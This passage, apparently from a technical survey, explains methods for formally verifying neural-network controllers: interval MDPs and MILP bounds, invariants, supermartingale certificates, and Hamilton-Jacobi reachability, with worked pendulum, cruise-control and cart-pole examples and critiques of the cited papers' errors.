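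Chaining short guarantees does not solve the problem either. Suppose a seven-step bound of 0.001 held for every state in some set, and every surviving run were back in the set after seven steps. Then 143 such blocks would cover 1,000 steps, with a failure probability of up to 0.13. But MOSAIC doesn't prove that runs return to the set. Proving that requires an invariant, which can also give guarantees for unbounded time.

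### Interval MDPs for randomised policies

MOSAIC requires a deterministic policy. If a network outputs a probability for each action, those probabilities usually change continuously across a box, so no finite number of cuts can make them constant within each region. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value, which makes the model an interval MDP. As before, a choice selects a region, but the probabilities can take any values in their ranges that add up to 1.

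In the example below, the network can push a pole left, push it right or do nothing. The third column gives the failure bound for the box that follows each action.

| Action | Range of probabilities in the region | Failure bound afterwards | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push left | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Push right | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

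The lower ends of the ranges add up to 0.6. The worst case gives the remaining 0.4 to the most dangerous outcomes first, so pushing left gets its full 0.4 and pushing right gets 0.3. The failure bound for the region is

$$0.4 \cdot 0.5 + 0.3 \cdot 0.2 + 0.3 \cdot 0 = 0.26.$$

A theorem again guarantees that the maximum over regions and probabilities is at least the true failure probability. The proof in the paper's appendix is flawed because it assigns every transition the upper end of its probability range, and in the example these add up to 1.5 rather than 1. The theorem still holds, because the induction works if the proof instead uses the network's true probabilities in a real state, which lie within the ranges and add up to 1.

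### Bounding the network's probabilities

To find the ranges, Bacci and Parker use mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear expression under linear constraints, some of whose variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets one variable $d$ that is either 0 or 1. If $z$ is the ReLU's input, $y$ its output and $M$ a number larger than any value in the network, the constraints

$$0 \le y - z \le M d, \qquad 0 \le y \le M(1-d)$$

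force $y = z$ when $d = 0$ and $y = 0$ when $d = 1$. This represents the ReLU exactly, whereas the linear relaxation in MOSAIC only encloses it.

The network's last step is not linear. It turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ of the $n$ actions into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_n}}.$$

The program avoids optimising this function directly. For each action, it computes the lowest possible score $l_j$ and the highest possible score $u_j$ over the region, which takes $2n$ optimisation problems. An action is most probable when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible, so

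$$p_j \le \frac{e^{u_j}}{e^{u_j} + \sum_{i \ne j} e^{l_i}}.$$

The lower bound reverses the roles. (The paper's printed formula has $1 - l_i$ in place of $l_i$, which is presumably a misprint. With two scores fixed at 0, it would give an "upper bound" of 0.27 on a probability of 0.5.)

Bounding each action's score separately ignores how the scores vary together. If two actions' scores both range from 0 to 1 over a region but are always equal, each action has probability 0.5 throughout the region, yet the computed range is 0.27 to 0.73. Smaller regions reduce this error.

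### Where to cut

The program keeps splitting a region until every action's probability varies by less than a limit $\phi$ within each piece. Since optimisation is slow, it first runs the network on 1,000 random states in the region. If any action's probability differs by more than $\phi$ between these states, it splits the region without solving any optimisation problems.

The same samples determine the cut. For each permitted direction, the program sorts the $m$ sampled states and tries different places to divide them. Let $q_i$ be the network's probability of taking some action in the $i$-th state, and let $Y_i$ be 1 for states on one side of the cut and 0 for those on the other. The program minimises the cross-entropy

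$$H = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big( Y_i \log q_i + (1 - Y_i)\log(1 - q_i) \big),$$

which is small if the action is likely on one side and unlikely on the other. For example, suppose the probability is 0.9 in the left half of a region and 0.1 in the right half. A cut in the middle gives $H \approx 0.11$, and a cut a quarter of the way along gives 0.65. The program also sets a minimum thickness, so that it doesn't produce endless thin slices.

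An unlucky sample can lead to a poor cut, which makes the model larger, but it can't make the guarantee wrong. The optimisation problems still bound the probabilities over the entire region, so sampling adds no statistical uncertainty.

### Rectangles, octagons and templates

The 2022 method allows not only boxes but also other template polyhedra, which are convex shapes whose faces must point in directions from a fixed list. Rectangles use only the coordinate axes, and octagons add the diagonals. An octagon in two variables therefore bounds each variable as well as their sum and difference.

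This matters in Bacci and Parker's cruise-control task, in which one car follows another. Suppose the front car is between 50 and 60 metres along the road and the controlled car is exactly 5 metres behind it. A rectangle includes every combination of a front-car position from 50 to 60 and a controlled-car position from 45 to 55, so it includes crashes that cannot happen. An octagon also records the 5-metre difference between the positions, which excludes those crashes.

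Bacci and Parker tested policies trained with PPO on three tasks, with a three-hour limit on each check. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. They typically used the longest horizons they could manage, which were 20 steps for a bouncing ball, 7 for cruise control and 6 for the pendulum.

In the bouncing-ball task, the controller must hit a ball with a paddle often enough to keep it bouncing. With octagons, the program took 33 minutes to prove that the ball never stops within 20 steps from the larger of two starting sets. With rectangles and the same settings otherwise, it took 30 minutes and gave an upper bound of 0.63 on the failure probability. The true probability is 0, so the 0.63 is due entirely to the choice of shape.

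The cruise-control results show the same effect. Each cell gives the bound on the probability of a crash within seven steps, with the running time in brackets. "Merging" means that if a new region lies inside one the program has already visited, the program reuses the visited region instead of adding a new state.

| Limit $\phi$ | Merging | Rectangles | Octagons | General templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
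| 0.5 | yes | 0.62 (29 min) | 0.12 (30 min) | 0.53 (34 min) |
| 0.33 | yes | 0.084 (85 min) | 0.078 (60 min) | 0.47 (70 min) |
| 0.5 | no | 0.17 (64 min) | 0.12 (52 min) | 0.16 (48 min) |
| 0.33 | no | 0.040 (176 min) | 0.031 (152 min) | 0.038 (113 min) |

All these bounds are sound, so the true failure probability from any start is at most the lowest of them, 0.031. The fastest check gave a bound twenty times higher. Octagons gave the best bound in every row. For the general templates, Bacci and Parker chose directions to match the boundaries between the network's decisions, hoping to need fewer regions. These templates were the fastest without merging but gave poor bounds with it. Bacci and Parker suspect this is because the templates group large areas that eventually overlap the unsafe states.

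The starting set for cruise control also includes states from which no controller can avoid a crash. In the worst of these, the controlled car is 3 metres behind the front car and 4 metres per second faster, and it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared. It would need a gap of 8 metres to slow to the front car's speed, so the two collide after about 0.84 seconds. By the same calculation, about 8% of the starting set eventually leads to a crash under any controller. The bound of 0.031 is possible only because the seven steps end before the first of these crashes.

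The pendulum was the hardest task, with three actions and strongly nonlinear motion. It started within 0.05 of both upright and zero speed. Using rectangles and $\phi = 0.5$, the program took about 70 minutes to show that the failure probability over six steps was at most 0.057. Merging reduced the distinct regions from 5,436 to 1,494 without changing the bound, but it saved no time. Runs with a smaller $\phi$ or other shapes exceeded the time limit.

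### Why the lower value is not a lower bound

The program can also compute a second, smaller number from an interval MDP by still taking the worst region but giving the transitions the most favourable probabilities in their ranges. The true failure probability need not lie between the two numbers.

Suppose a box has two regions. In the left region, the next step fails with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and in the right region it never fails. The left region is worse, so the two numbers are 0.1 and 0.3. A pole that starts in the right region has a failure probability of 0, which is below both. Even for a pole that starts in the left region, the smaller number can be too high, because the model marks a box as failed even if only a corner of it touches the failure set.

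A lower bound valid for every start in the box would need the minimum over both regions and probabilities, and a box could count as failed only if it lay entirely in the failure set. Bacci and Parker suggest that the smaller number could still guide refinement. A large gap between the two numbers is a sign that wide probability ranges are causing the pessimism and that further cuts might help.

### Larger networks and newer abstractions

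Gross and Spieker criticise these methods for scaling poorly to networks with many layers and neurons. Their experiments do not test this claim, but it fits how the methods work. Every ReLU adds a variable that must be 0 or 1, and the program may have to solve several optimisation problems for each of thousands of regions. In the 2022 experiments, most of the running time went into building the abstraction rather than solving the finished model. COOL-MC avoids this computation, but only for discrete states.

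Manganaris and colleagues raise two further objections to verifying neural controllers through discrete abstractions: the number of abstract states explodes, and assuming that a discrete model represents the environment faithfully is usually unrealistic. The second objection applies only partly to MOSAIC. Its boxes over-approximate the continuous model, so replacing states with boxes cannot hide a failure, but an error in the equations of motion or in the repeat probability could.

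Recent work on interval MDPs has addressed the size and precision of the abstraction, but much of it computes a new policy instead of checking a trained network. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, 2026) reduces the size by estimating a separate distribution for each state variable. With four variables and 20 cells for each, a joint distribution over the next cell has 160,000 entries, whereas four separate distributions have 80 in total. On benchmarks including a pendulum swing-up, this approach used up to 23 times less memory than an earlier interval-MDP method, and its guaranteed success probabilities were up to 25 percentage points higher.

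The reduction requires the variables' next values to be independent, given the current state and action. MOSAIC's faults break this assumption, because a repeated push changes the pole's angle and speed together. The method also requires known limits on how quickly the dynamics change from one state to the next.

*DARSY* (2026) builds interval MDPs from samples when the dynamics are unknown. For each region and action, it uses a small batch of samples to find the likely successor regions and a separate batch to compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of reaching each one. Any probability of landing elsewhere goes to a sink state that counts as failure. A union bound over all the intervals then gives a guarantee that is statistical, unlike MOSAIC's.

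Refining the grid does not always make an interval MDP useful. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) proves that a standard construction on a uniform grid can give the trivial bounds of 0 and 1 on the probability of satisfying a simple reach-avoid property. Information is lost when, for example, a cell moves by half its width. Its image then lies half in one cell and half in the next, so each of the two gets a probability range from 0 to 1. MOSAIC avoids this particular loss by creating a new box around each image instead of fitting it to a fixed grid, but the number of boxes then grows with every step.

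## The inverted pendulum for unbounded time: invariants and supermartingale certificates

Extending MOSAIC's seven-step horizon would still leave it finite, but proving that the pole never falls requires covering infinitely many steps. A certificate does this with a condition on a single step. If the condition holds in every relevant state, it holds at every step of every run, and a short argument then derives a property of the whole run.

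The simplest certificate is an invariant, a set that the closed loop never leaves. To prove safety, it has to contain all the starting states and no unsafe ones. In the earlier cart example, the network halves the cart's distance from the origin at each step. If a gust can also shift the cart by up to 0.3, then from anywhere between −1 and 1, its next position lies between −0.8 and 0.8. The range from −1 to 1 is an invariant, so this one calculation covers unlimited time. The naive enclosure from that example would give ±1.8, and the proof would fail.

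### Forgetting where the car is

For the aircraft, Teuber and colleagues could start from an invariant that others had proved. In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) search for one automatically. Their program computes over-approximated reachable sets $X_0, X_1, X_2, \ldots$ and compares each new set with the earlier ones. If some $X_k$ lies within the union of $X_0, \ldots, X_{k-1}$, another step adds no states, so the union is an invariant. If a set contains an unsafe state first, the result is inconclusive. The program may also run forever without either happening.

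Whether the sets ever stop growing depends on their shape. In the cruise-control task, where the front car drives at a constant 28 metres per second, rectangles again include crashes that can't happen. Octagons exclude these crashes but also bound each car's position on the road. Since both cars keep moving, each new octagon lies further along the road and never fits inside the earlier ones. Bacci and colleagues therefore designed a template that bounds the gap between the cars and their difference in speed, but not their positions. For cart-pole, they likewise kept only the pole's angle and angular velocity. A person has to choose these templates for each task.

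They trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units and limited each proof attempt to 300 seconds. The last two columns are averages over the successful proofs.

| Task | Networks verified | Steps until the sets stopped growing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, rectangles | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball, octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
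| Cruise control, sensor error up to 0.05 | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

For cart-pole with the longer step, the program obtained a proof for all time after following an average of two seconds of motion, whereas training episodes lasted at most 8,000 steps. The proof shows only that the pole's angle stays within 12 degrees. Bacci and colleagues removed the limits on the cart's position, so a verified policy may keep the pole upright while the cart rolls away indefinitely.

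They also write that only a few cruise-control networks "retained safety" under sensor error. The experiment doesn't show that, because the program can't prove a network unsafe. The other 17 networks may be unsafe, or the sets may have been too loose or too slow to settle.

The cruise-control results have a further problem. According to the paper, the following car starts as little as 30 metres behind the car in front, drives 8 metres per second faster and can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. The gap shrinks by at least 32 metres before the speeds match, so every policy crashes from the closest start. The twenty safety proofs can't be correct for this model, so at least one of the printed numbers is presumably wrong. The proofs may well be correct for the model in the software, but readers can't tell from the paper what that model is.

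A network that fails such a check can still be useful if something else enforces the invariant. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a toolchain that learns a simpler program and an invariant for it. At run time, this program acts as a shield, correcting the network's action only if that action could violate the invariant. The guarantee applies to the network and shield together.

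### A pendulum in random noise

An invariant must hold under every possible sequence of disturbances. If a long series of gusts in the same direction can knock the pendulum over, no invariant can rule out a fall, even if such a series is extremely unlikely, so a certificate for this case has to use the probabilities of the disturbances.

In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) added random noise to the angle and angular velocity of an inverted pendulum at every step. The noise has a triangular distribution, so it is bounded and small disturbances are more likely than large ones. A network with two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs controls the torque. The pendulum starts where the absolute values of its angle and angular velocity add up to at most 0.5, and the target is the region where they add up to at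 most 0.2. The target can't be a single point, because the noise would immediately push the pendulum away from it.

Their certificate is a ranking supermartingale, a function $V$ that is never negative and whose expected value drops by at least a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ in each step outside the target:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x\big] \le V(x) - \varepsilon.$$

Since $V$ can't fall below zero, the drops can't go on forever. The expected number of steps to the target is at most $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$, so the pendulum reaches it with probability 1. For example, if $V(x_0) = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the pendulum needs at most 50 steps on average, and by Markov's inequality the probability of needing 1,000 or more is at most 5%.

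The program found and verified a suitable $V$ for the pendulum in 176 seconds. A second system, also with two state variables, took 559 seconds. Lechner and colleagues describe the result as stability, meaning that the system reaches the target and stays there. However, they assume that the system can't leave the target once inside, and their algorithm doesn't check this. Their model also excludes a fall, because it assumes that a run never leaves the outer region on which $V$ is defined.

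### Reaching the target before falling

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, added an unsafe set and a required probability $p$. Their certificate, a reach-avoid supermartingale, has to satisfy four conditions:

- $V(x) \ge 0$ everywhere.
- $V(x) \le 1$ at every starting state.
- $V(x) \ge 1/(1-p)$ at every unsafe state.
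- Outside the target, wherever $V(x) < 1/(1-p)$, the expected value of $V$ drops by at least $\varepsilon > 0$ in one step.

A run can become unsafe only if $V$ climbs from at most 1 to at least $1/(1-p)$, although on average it goes down. Suppose a pendulum's tilt takes whole-number values from 0 to 4. It starts at 1, the target is 0, and at 4 the pendulum has fallen over. Each step lowers the tilt by one with probability 0.8 and raises it by one with probability 0.2. Now take $V(k) = 3^{k-1}$, which gives

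$$V(0) = \tfrac13,\quad V(1) = 1,\quad V(2) = 3,\quad V(3) = 9,\quad V(4) = 27.$$

From tilt 1, 2 or 3, the expected next value is $0.8 \cdot V/3 + 0.2 \cdot 3V$, about $0.87V$, so $V$ drops by at least 0.13 on average. The value at tilt 4 must be at least $1/(1-p)$, which allows $p = 26/27$. The certificate proves that the pendulum reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.963.

To see why the conditions are enough, write $\lambda = 1/(1-p)$ and follow $V$ along a run. Once the run enters the target, replace the value by 0 from then on. If $V$ reaches $\lambda$ first, replace it by $\lambda$ from then on. Call the resulting sequence $M_0, M_1, M_2, \ldots$. Its expected next value is never above its current value, which makes it a supermartingale, and so $\mathbb{E}[M_t] \le M_0 \le 1$ at every time $t$. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the sequence has reached $\lambda$ by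 time $t$. Since it then stays at $\lambda$ and is otherwise never negative,

$$\lambda\, q_t \le \mathbb{E}[M_t] \le 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q_t \le \frac{1}{\lambda} = 1-p.$$

The bound is the same for every $t$, so it holds for unlimited time. The run also can't continue forever without reaching one of the two outcomes, because a drop of $\varepsilon$ per step limits the expected time to reach one to $1/\varepsilon$ steps. That outcome is the target with probability at least $p$.

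In the example, the pendulum falls with probability 1/85, or 0.012, while the certificate proves only that this probability is at most 0.037. A better choice of $V$ would tighten the bound. The guarantee covers only the model. If each step in fact raised the tilt with probability 0.3, the pendulum would fall with probability 0.047, which exceeds the bound.

The noise must also be independent from step to step. A gust that lasts for several steps violates this assumption unless the engineer adds the wind as another state variable.

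The guarantee has no deadline, but it ends when the run enters the target. A pendulum that gets close to upright and falls a minute later counts as a success. To prove that it never falls, an analyst can remove the target and require only that $V$ doesn't rise on average, because a non-negative $V$ can't keep falling by a fixed amount forever.

### Training V and checking it

For a real pendulum, nobody can guess $V$ as easily as $3^{k-1}$. Žikelić and colleagues make it a second neural network and alternate between a learner, which trains it, and a verifier, which checks it:

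1. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a first policy.
2. The learner trains $V$ on a set of sample states, with a penalty wherever it violates one of the conditions. It can adjust the policy at the same time.
3. The verifier covers the state space with a grid and checks slightly stricter versions of the conditions.
4. If every check passes, $V$ is a certificate. Otherwise, the verifier adds the states that failed to the learner's sample and makes the grid finer, and the loop returns to the second step.
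5. If time runs out, the answer is "unknown".

The learner estimates the expected next value of $V$ from samples, but the verifier can't, because sampling would give only a statistical guarantee. Instead, the verifier divides the possible noise into cells, uses interval arithmetic to compute an upper bound on the next value of $V$ for each cell, and averages these bounds, weighted by the cells' probabilities.

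The grid covers only finitely many states, and Lipschitz constants extend the check to the rest. Let $L_V$, $L_\pi$ and $L_f$ be the Lipschitz constants of $V$, the policy and the dynamics, and suppose every state $x$ is within a distance $\tau$ of some grid point $\tilde x$. Moving from $\tilde x$ to $x$ changes the action by at most $L_\pi\tau$ and the next state by at most $L_f(L_\pi+1)\tau$. The expected next value of $V$ can therefore rise by at most $L_V L_f(L_\pi+1)\tau$, while the current value can fall by at most $L_V\tau$. So it is enough to check at each grid point that

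$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(f(\tilde x, \pi(\tilde x), \omega))\big] < V(\tilde x) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi+1)+1\big),$$

where $\omega$ is the noise.

If $L_V = 20$, $L_f = 1$ and $L_\pi = 4$, then $K = 120$. With $\tau = 0.01$, $V$ would have to drop by more than 1.2 at every grid point, which is impossible at a starting state because $V$ is at most 1 there and can't become negative. With $\tau = 0.001$, the required drop is 0.12. Smaller Lipschitz constants also reduce the required drop, so the learner penalises large ones in both networks, which has a similar effect to set-based training.

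Marzari and colleagues write that methods of this kind "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden", and the number of grid points needed supports this. Lechner and colleagues used $\tau = 0.01$ for the pendulum, which takes about 4,200 grid points outside the target. With 100 points along each axis, a grid has 10,000 points for a pendulum with two variables, 100 million for a cart-pole with four and a trillion for a drone with six. Lechner and colleagues name this exponential growth as the main limitation of their method.

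### What the loop certified and where it failed

Žikelić and colleagues ran the loop for up to three hours on each of three tasks. The policy and $V$ each had two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs. They tried several values of $p$ and reported the highest one the program could prove. For comparison, they also trained a ranking supermartingale ignoring the unsafe set, rescaled it to be at most 1 at the start, and calculated the probability from its lowest value on the unsafe states.

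| Task | Ranking supermartingale, rescaled | Reach-avoid supermartingale |
|---|---|---|
| Two-variable linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Avoiding two obstacles | failed | 90.4% |

For the pendulum, the rescaled function rises to only about 1.9 on the unsafe states, whereas the reach-avoid certificate rises to about 12.7. The rescaled function was not trained to be high there.

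These percentages are lower bounds, and the policies may succeed much more often. They are also not statistical estimates, so trying many candidates for $V$ doesn't weaken them the way testing many checkpoints and keeping the best score would. The loop changed the policies as well as the certificates, so the 92.1% applies to the final pendulum policy, not the one that reinforcement learning produced.

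In a second experiment, the researchers began with policies given only a fifth as much training. When they kept these policies fixed and trained only $V$, the program failed on all three tasks after seven to ten rounds. When it could also adjust the policy, it proved 96.7% for the linear system after four rounds and 80.9% for obstacle avoidance after three, but still failed on the pendulum.

Žikelić and colleagues describe this as repairing unsafe policies, but the failures alone don't show that the original policies were unsafe. The learner may find no suitable $V$ for a policy that meets the requirement, because the grid is too coarse, the Lipschitz bounds are too loose or the training of $V$ gets stuck. The verifier's counterexamples are states where the current $V$ violates a condition, and a run through such a state may still reach the target safely. Proving that a policy fails would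 need a different method, such as simulation with a confidence interval.

### Why high probabilities need a steep V

A guarantee of 90% is far too weak for most safety-critical uses, but the method becomes rapidly harder as $p$ approaches 1. The value of $V$ on unsafe states has to be at least 10 for $p = 0.9$ and 100,000 for $p = 0.99999$. For $p = 1$ it would be infinite, so the method can't prove certainty when there is an unsafe set. $V$ has to rise from at most 1 to this value over the distance $D$ between the starting states and the unsafe ones, which forces

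$$L_V \ge \frac{1}{D}\Big(\frac{1}{1-p} - 1\Big).$$

$V$ can drop by at most 1 at a starting state, so $\tau K$ must be below 1, and a larger $L_V$ requires a finer grid everywhere. Raising the required probability from 0.9 to 0.99999 multiplies the lower bound on $L_V$ by 11,111. In two dimensions, this increases the minimum number of grid points by a factor of more than 100 million.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate instead. It has to be at most 0 at the start and at least $\ln\frac{1}{1-p}$ on unsafe states, and the condition on each step becomes

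$$\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(x_{t+1})} \mid x_t = x\big] \le V(x) - \varepsilon.$$

If $V$ meets these conditions, $e^V$ is a reach-avoid supermartingale, so the earlier proof still applies. The table compares the two versions for $D = 0.5$.

| Required probability | Level on unsafe states | Smallest possible $L_V$ | Level, logarithmic | Smallest possible $L_V$, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 18 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
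| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,998 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 199,998 | 11.5 | 23.0 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 1,999,998 | 13.8 | 27.6 |

In the small pendulum example, the gain comes from taking a logarithm to even out the slope. The function $3^{k-1}$ rises by 2 between tilts 1 and 2 but by 18 between tilts 3 and 4, and a single Lipschitz constant has to cover the steepest part. The function's logarithm rises by about 1.1 at every step.

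The logarithmic version's condition is harder to meet than an equal drop in the average of $V$, because the exponential gives extra weight to rare upward jumps. (The paper prints "easier" instead of "harder", presumably by mistake, since its next sentence describes this as a disadvantage.) According to Badings and colleagues, the much lower level on unsafe states outweighs this disadvantage in practice.

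They also compute tighter bounds on the Lipschitz constants. Finding a network's smallest Lipschitz constant is intractable, and earlier verifiers used loose upper bounds, which made $K$ unnecessarily large. Badings and colleagues measure distances in each layer with suitably weighted norms, which gives much smaller bounds with little extra computation. Their verifier also refines the grid only at points where refinement could remove a violation.

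With these changes, they report proofs for probabilities as high as 99.9999%. Their learner, too, may update the policy as it runs. At probabilities this high, small errors in the noise model matter. If the pendulum in the example fell over at tilt 11 instead of 4, it would fall with a probability of 0.7 in a million. If each step then raised the tilt with probability 0.21 instead of 0.2, this would become 1.3 in a million, and a guarantee of 99.9999% would no longer be true.

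### Returning to the charger forever

A reach-avoid property is settled once the run reaches the target, but "keep returning to the charger" applies forever. This is an $\omega$-regular property, meaning that an automaton over infinite sequences can express it. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy extended supermartingale certificates to $\omega$-regular properties in 2024.

A ranking supermartingale is enough to prove recurrence. Suppose $V$ drops by at least $\varepsilon$ on average in every state except at the charger, where it may jump back up to any finite value. After each visit, the expected time until the next is finite, so the robot returns with probability 1 each time and therefore visits the charger infinitely often with probability 1. The pendulum certificate of Lechner and colleagues likewise remains useful even if noise can push the pendulum out of the target. As long as runs stay in the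 outer region, the certificate proves that the pendulum returns with probability 1 each time it leaves.

For a more complex formula, $V$ also depends on the automaton's mode. Suppose the robot that has to keep visiting two offices moves one metre per step, and the offices are 10 metres apart. The automaton's first mode lasts until the robot reaches office 2, and the second until it reaches office 1. The automaton accepts each time the robot completes a round. Let $V$ be the distance to office 2 plus 10 in the first mode, and the distance to office 1 in the second. It falls by 1 with every step, from 20 at the beginning of a round to 0 at the end, and then jumps back to 20. If each move fails with probability 0.2, $V$ still falls by 0.8 per step on average, and a round takes an average of 25 steps. Each mode needs its own copy of the grid, so checking longer formulas takes more computation.

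Reach-avoid certificates alone can't prove recurrence if $p$ is below 1. CLAPS, which combines proofs for separate reach-avoid steps, suits tasks with finitely many stages. Two stages with a guarantee of 0.921 each have a combined guarantee of 0.848. But the charger requirement involves infinitely many round trips, and any fixed risk per trip reduces the combined guarantee to 0.

A proof that recurrence holds with some probability below 1 therefore has to confine the risk to the beginning. A reach-avoid certificate can show that the robot enters some set with probability at least 0.95 without first falling into a hole. If that set is an invariant without holes, and a ranking supermartingale proves recurrence inside it, then $(G\,\neg hole) \wedge (G\,F\,charger)$ holds with probability at least 0.95. The invariant serves the same purpose as the charger loop on the slippery grid, where the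 only risk was in reaching the loop.

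## Neural value functions as safety guarantees: correcting a learned safe set

A supermartingale certificate can be any function that passes the checks, and the learner has to find one. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, uses one specific function, which gives the exact safety value of every state. The function's sign separates safe states from unsafe ones, and its gradient gives a policy that keeps the system in the safe set. Computing this function exactly is feasible only for systems with a few state variables. Neural networks can approximate it for systems with nine or ten, but the approximation may have the wrong sign, so engineers have to correct the learned safe set before they rely on it.

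### The smallest margin along the way

Let $l(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with $l(x) \le 0$ in a collision. The value of $x$ at time $t$ is

$$V(x,t) = \inf_{d}\,\sup_{u}\,\min_{t \le \tau \le T} l(\xi(\tau)),$$

where $\xi$ is the run from $x$ under the control $u$ and the disturbance $d$. An ordinary value function adds up rewards. This one keeps only the smallest margin of the whole run, assuming the best control and the worst disturbance. According to Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, the disturbance can stand for wind, a hostile vehicle or errors in the model. The states with $V \le 0$ form the backward reachable tube, from which the disturbance can force a collision by time $T$ whatever the controller does. (The reachable sets in the docking problem run forward, from a set of starts under a fixed network.)

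Suppose a car is 3 metres from a wall and approaches it at 2 metres per second. Its brakes can decelerate it at 1 metre per second squared, but a wet road may reduce this to 0.8. In the worst case the car needs 2.5 metres to stop, so the value is 0.5, although the current margin is 3. At 2.5 metres per second it needs 3.9 metres, and the value is −0.9. The value also depends on the horizon. If $T$ is only one second away, the faster car is still 0.9 metres from the wall at that time, so its value is positive.

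The safety policy picks the action $u$ that maximises $\min_d \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d)$, where $f$ is the rate of change of the state. This steers the car toward higher values as fast as the worst disturbance allows. Another policy can drive most of the time, as long as the safety policy takes over at the boundary of the unsafe set.

Classical solvers compute $V$ on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does for the grids used to check supermartingales. Bansal and Tomlin put the practical limit at five variables. Attempts at seven used very coarse grids, and numerical errors built up quickly.

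### A Bellman equation for the worst moment

Reinforcement learning offers a way around the grid. In discrete time, with an unlimited horizon and no disturbance, the safety value satisfies

$$V(x) = \min\big\{\,l(x),\; \max_u V(f(x,u))\,\big\},$$

where $f(x,u)$ now denotes the next state. A learner can't use this equation directly. For a parked car with a margin of 1, it reduces to $V = \min\{1, V\}$, which every number up to 1 solves. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, add a discount factor $\gamma < 1$:

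$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,l(x) + \gamma \min\big\{\,l(x),\; \max_u V(f(x,u))\,\big\}.$$

For the parked car, only $V = 1$ solves this version. In general, if two candidate tables differ by at most $D$ in any state, neither maximising over actions nor taking the minimum with the same $l(x)$ can increase that difference. The factor $\gamma$ then shrinks it, so after one update of every state the tables differ by at most $\gamma D$. Such an update is called a contraction, and repeating it leads to the same unique solution from any starting table. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this property guarantees that learning converges. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) proves the corresponding result for reach-avoid properties.

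The unique solution answers a slightly different question, however. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that an episode continues, and an episode that ends early may end before the crash. If a car has a margin of 1 for $n$ steps and then unavoidably crashes, with a margin of −1, its discounted value is

$$V = 1 - 2\gamma^n.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is positive for every $n \geq 69$, so even a perfectly converged table marks the car as safe when it is certain to crash. The discount can only raise the value, because it replaces part of the minimum with the current margin, so in collision avoidance its only errors are to mark unsafe states as safe. These errors vanish only as $\gamma$ approaches 1. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the discount as ad hoc. In reach-avoid tasks, the discount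 can instead make the learned set too small. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) credits a newer discounted value function with fixing this problem.

Fisac and colleagues checked Q-learning against analytic and numerical solutions, then trained networks for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. At that size there is usually no exact solution to compare with. The contraction argument also doesn't apply to networks, because updating the value of one state changes the values of others, as with the Mars rover's critic.

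### Fitting a network to the differential equation

DeepReach takes a different route and needs no discount. In continuous time, the value function satisfies

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + H,\;\; l - V\Big\} = 0, \qquad H = \max_u \min_d\, \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d),$$

with $V(x,T) = l(x)$ at the final time. The first term is the rate at which $V$ changes along a run in which both sides play perfectly. The equation therefore describes two cases: either the worst moment is still to come and the value stays constant, or the worst moment is now and the value equals the current margin.

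Bansal and Tomlin train a network $V_\theta(x,t)$ to make the left-hand side, called the residual, as close to zero as possible at randomly chosen states and times. They don't need examples of correct values, except at time $T$, where the value is $l(x)$. Without that condition, the network could learn a useless constant, which also satisfies the equation. Training begins at $T$ and gradually extends to earlier times. The network has three layers of 512 sine units. With ReLUs and other common units, the errors were about ten times larger. These errors matter even more because the policy depends on the slope of the network.

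| Task | State variables | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle chases another, relative position | 3 | 16 hours |
| Same chase, both positions | 6 | 17 hours |
| One pursuer, two evaders | 9 | 20 hours |
| Two cars pass a stranded vehicle | 10 | 25 hours |

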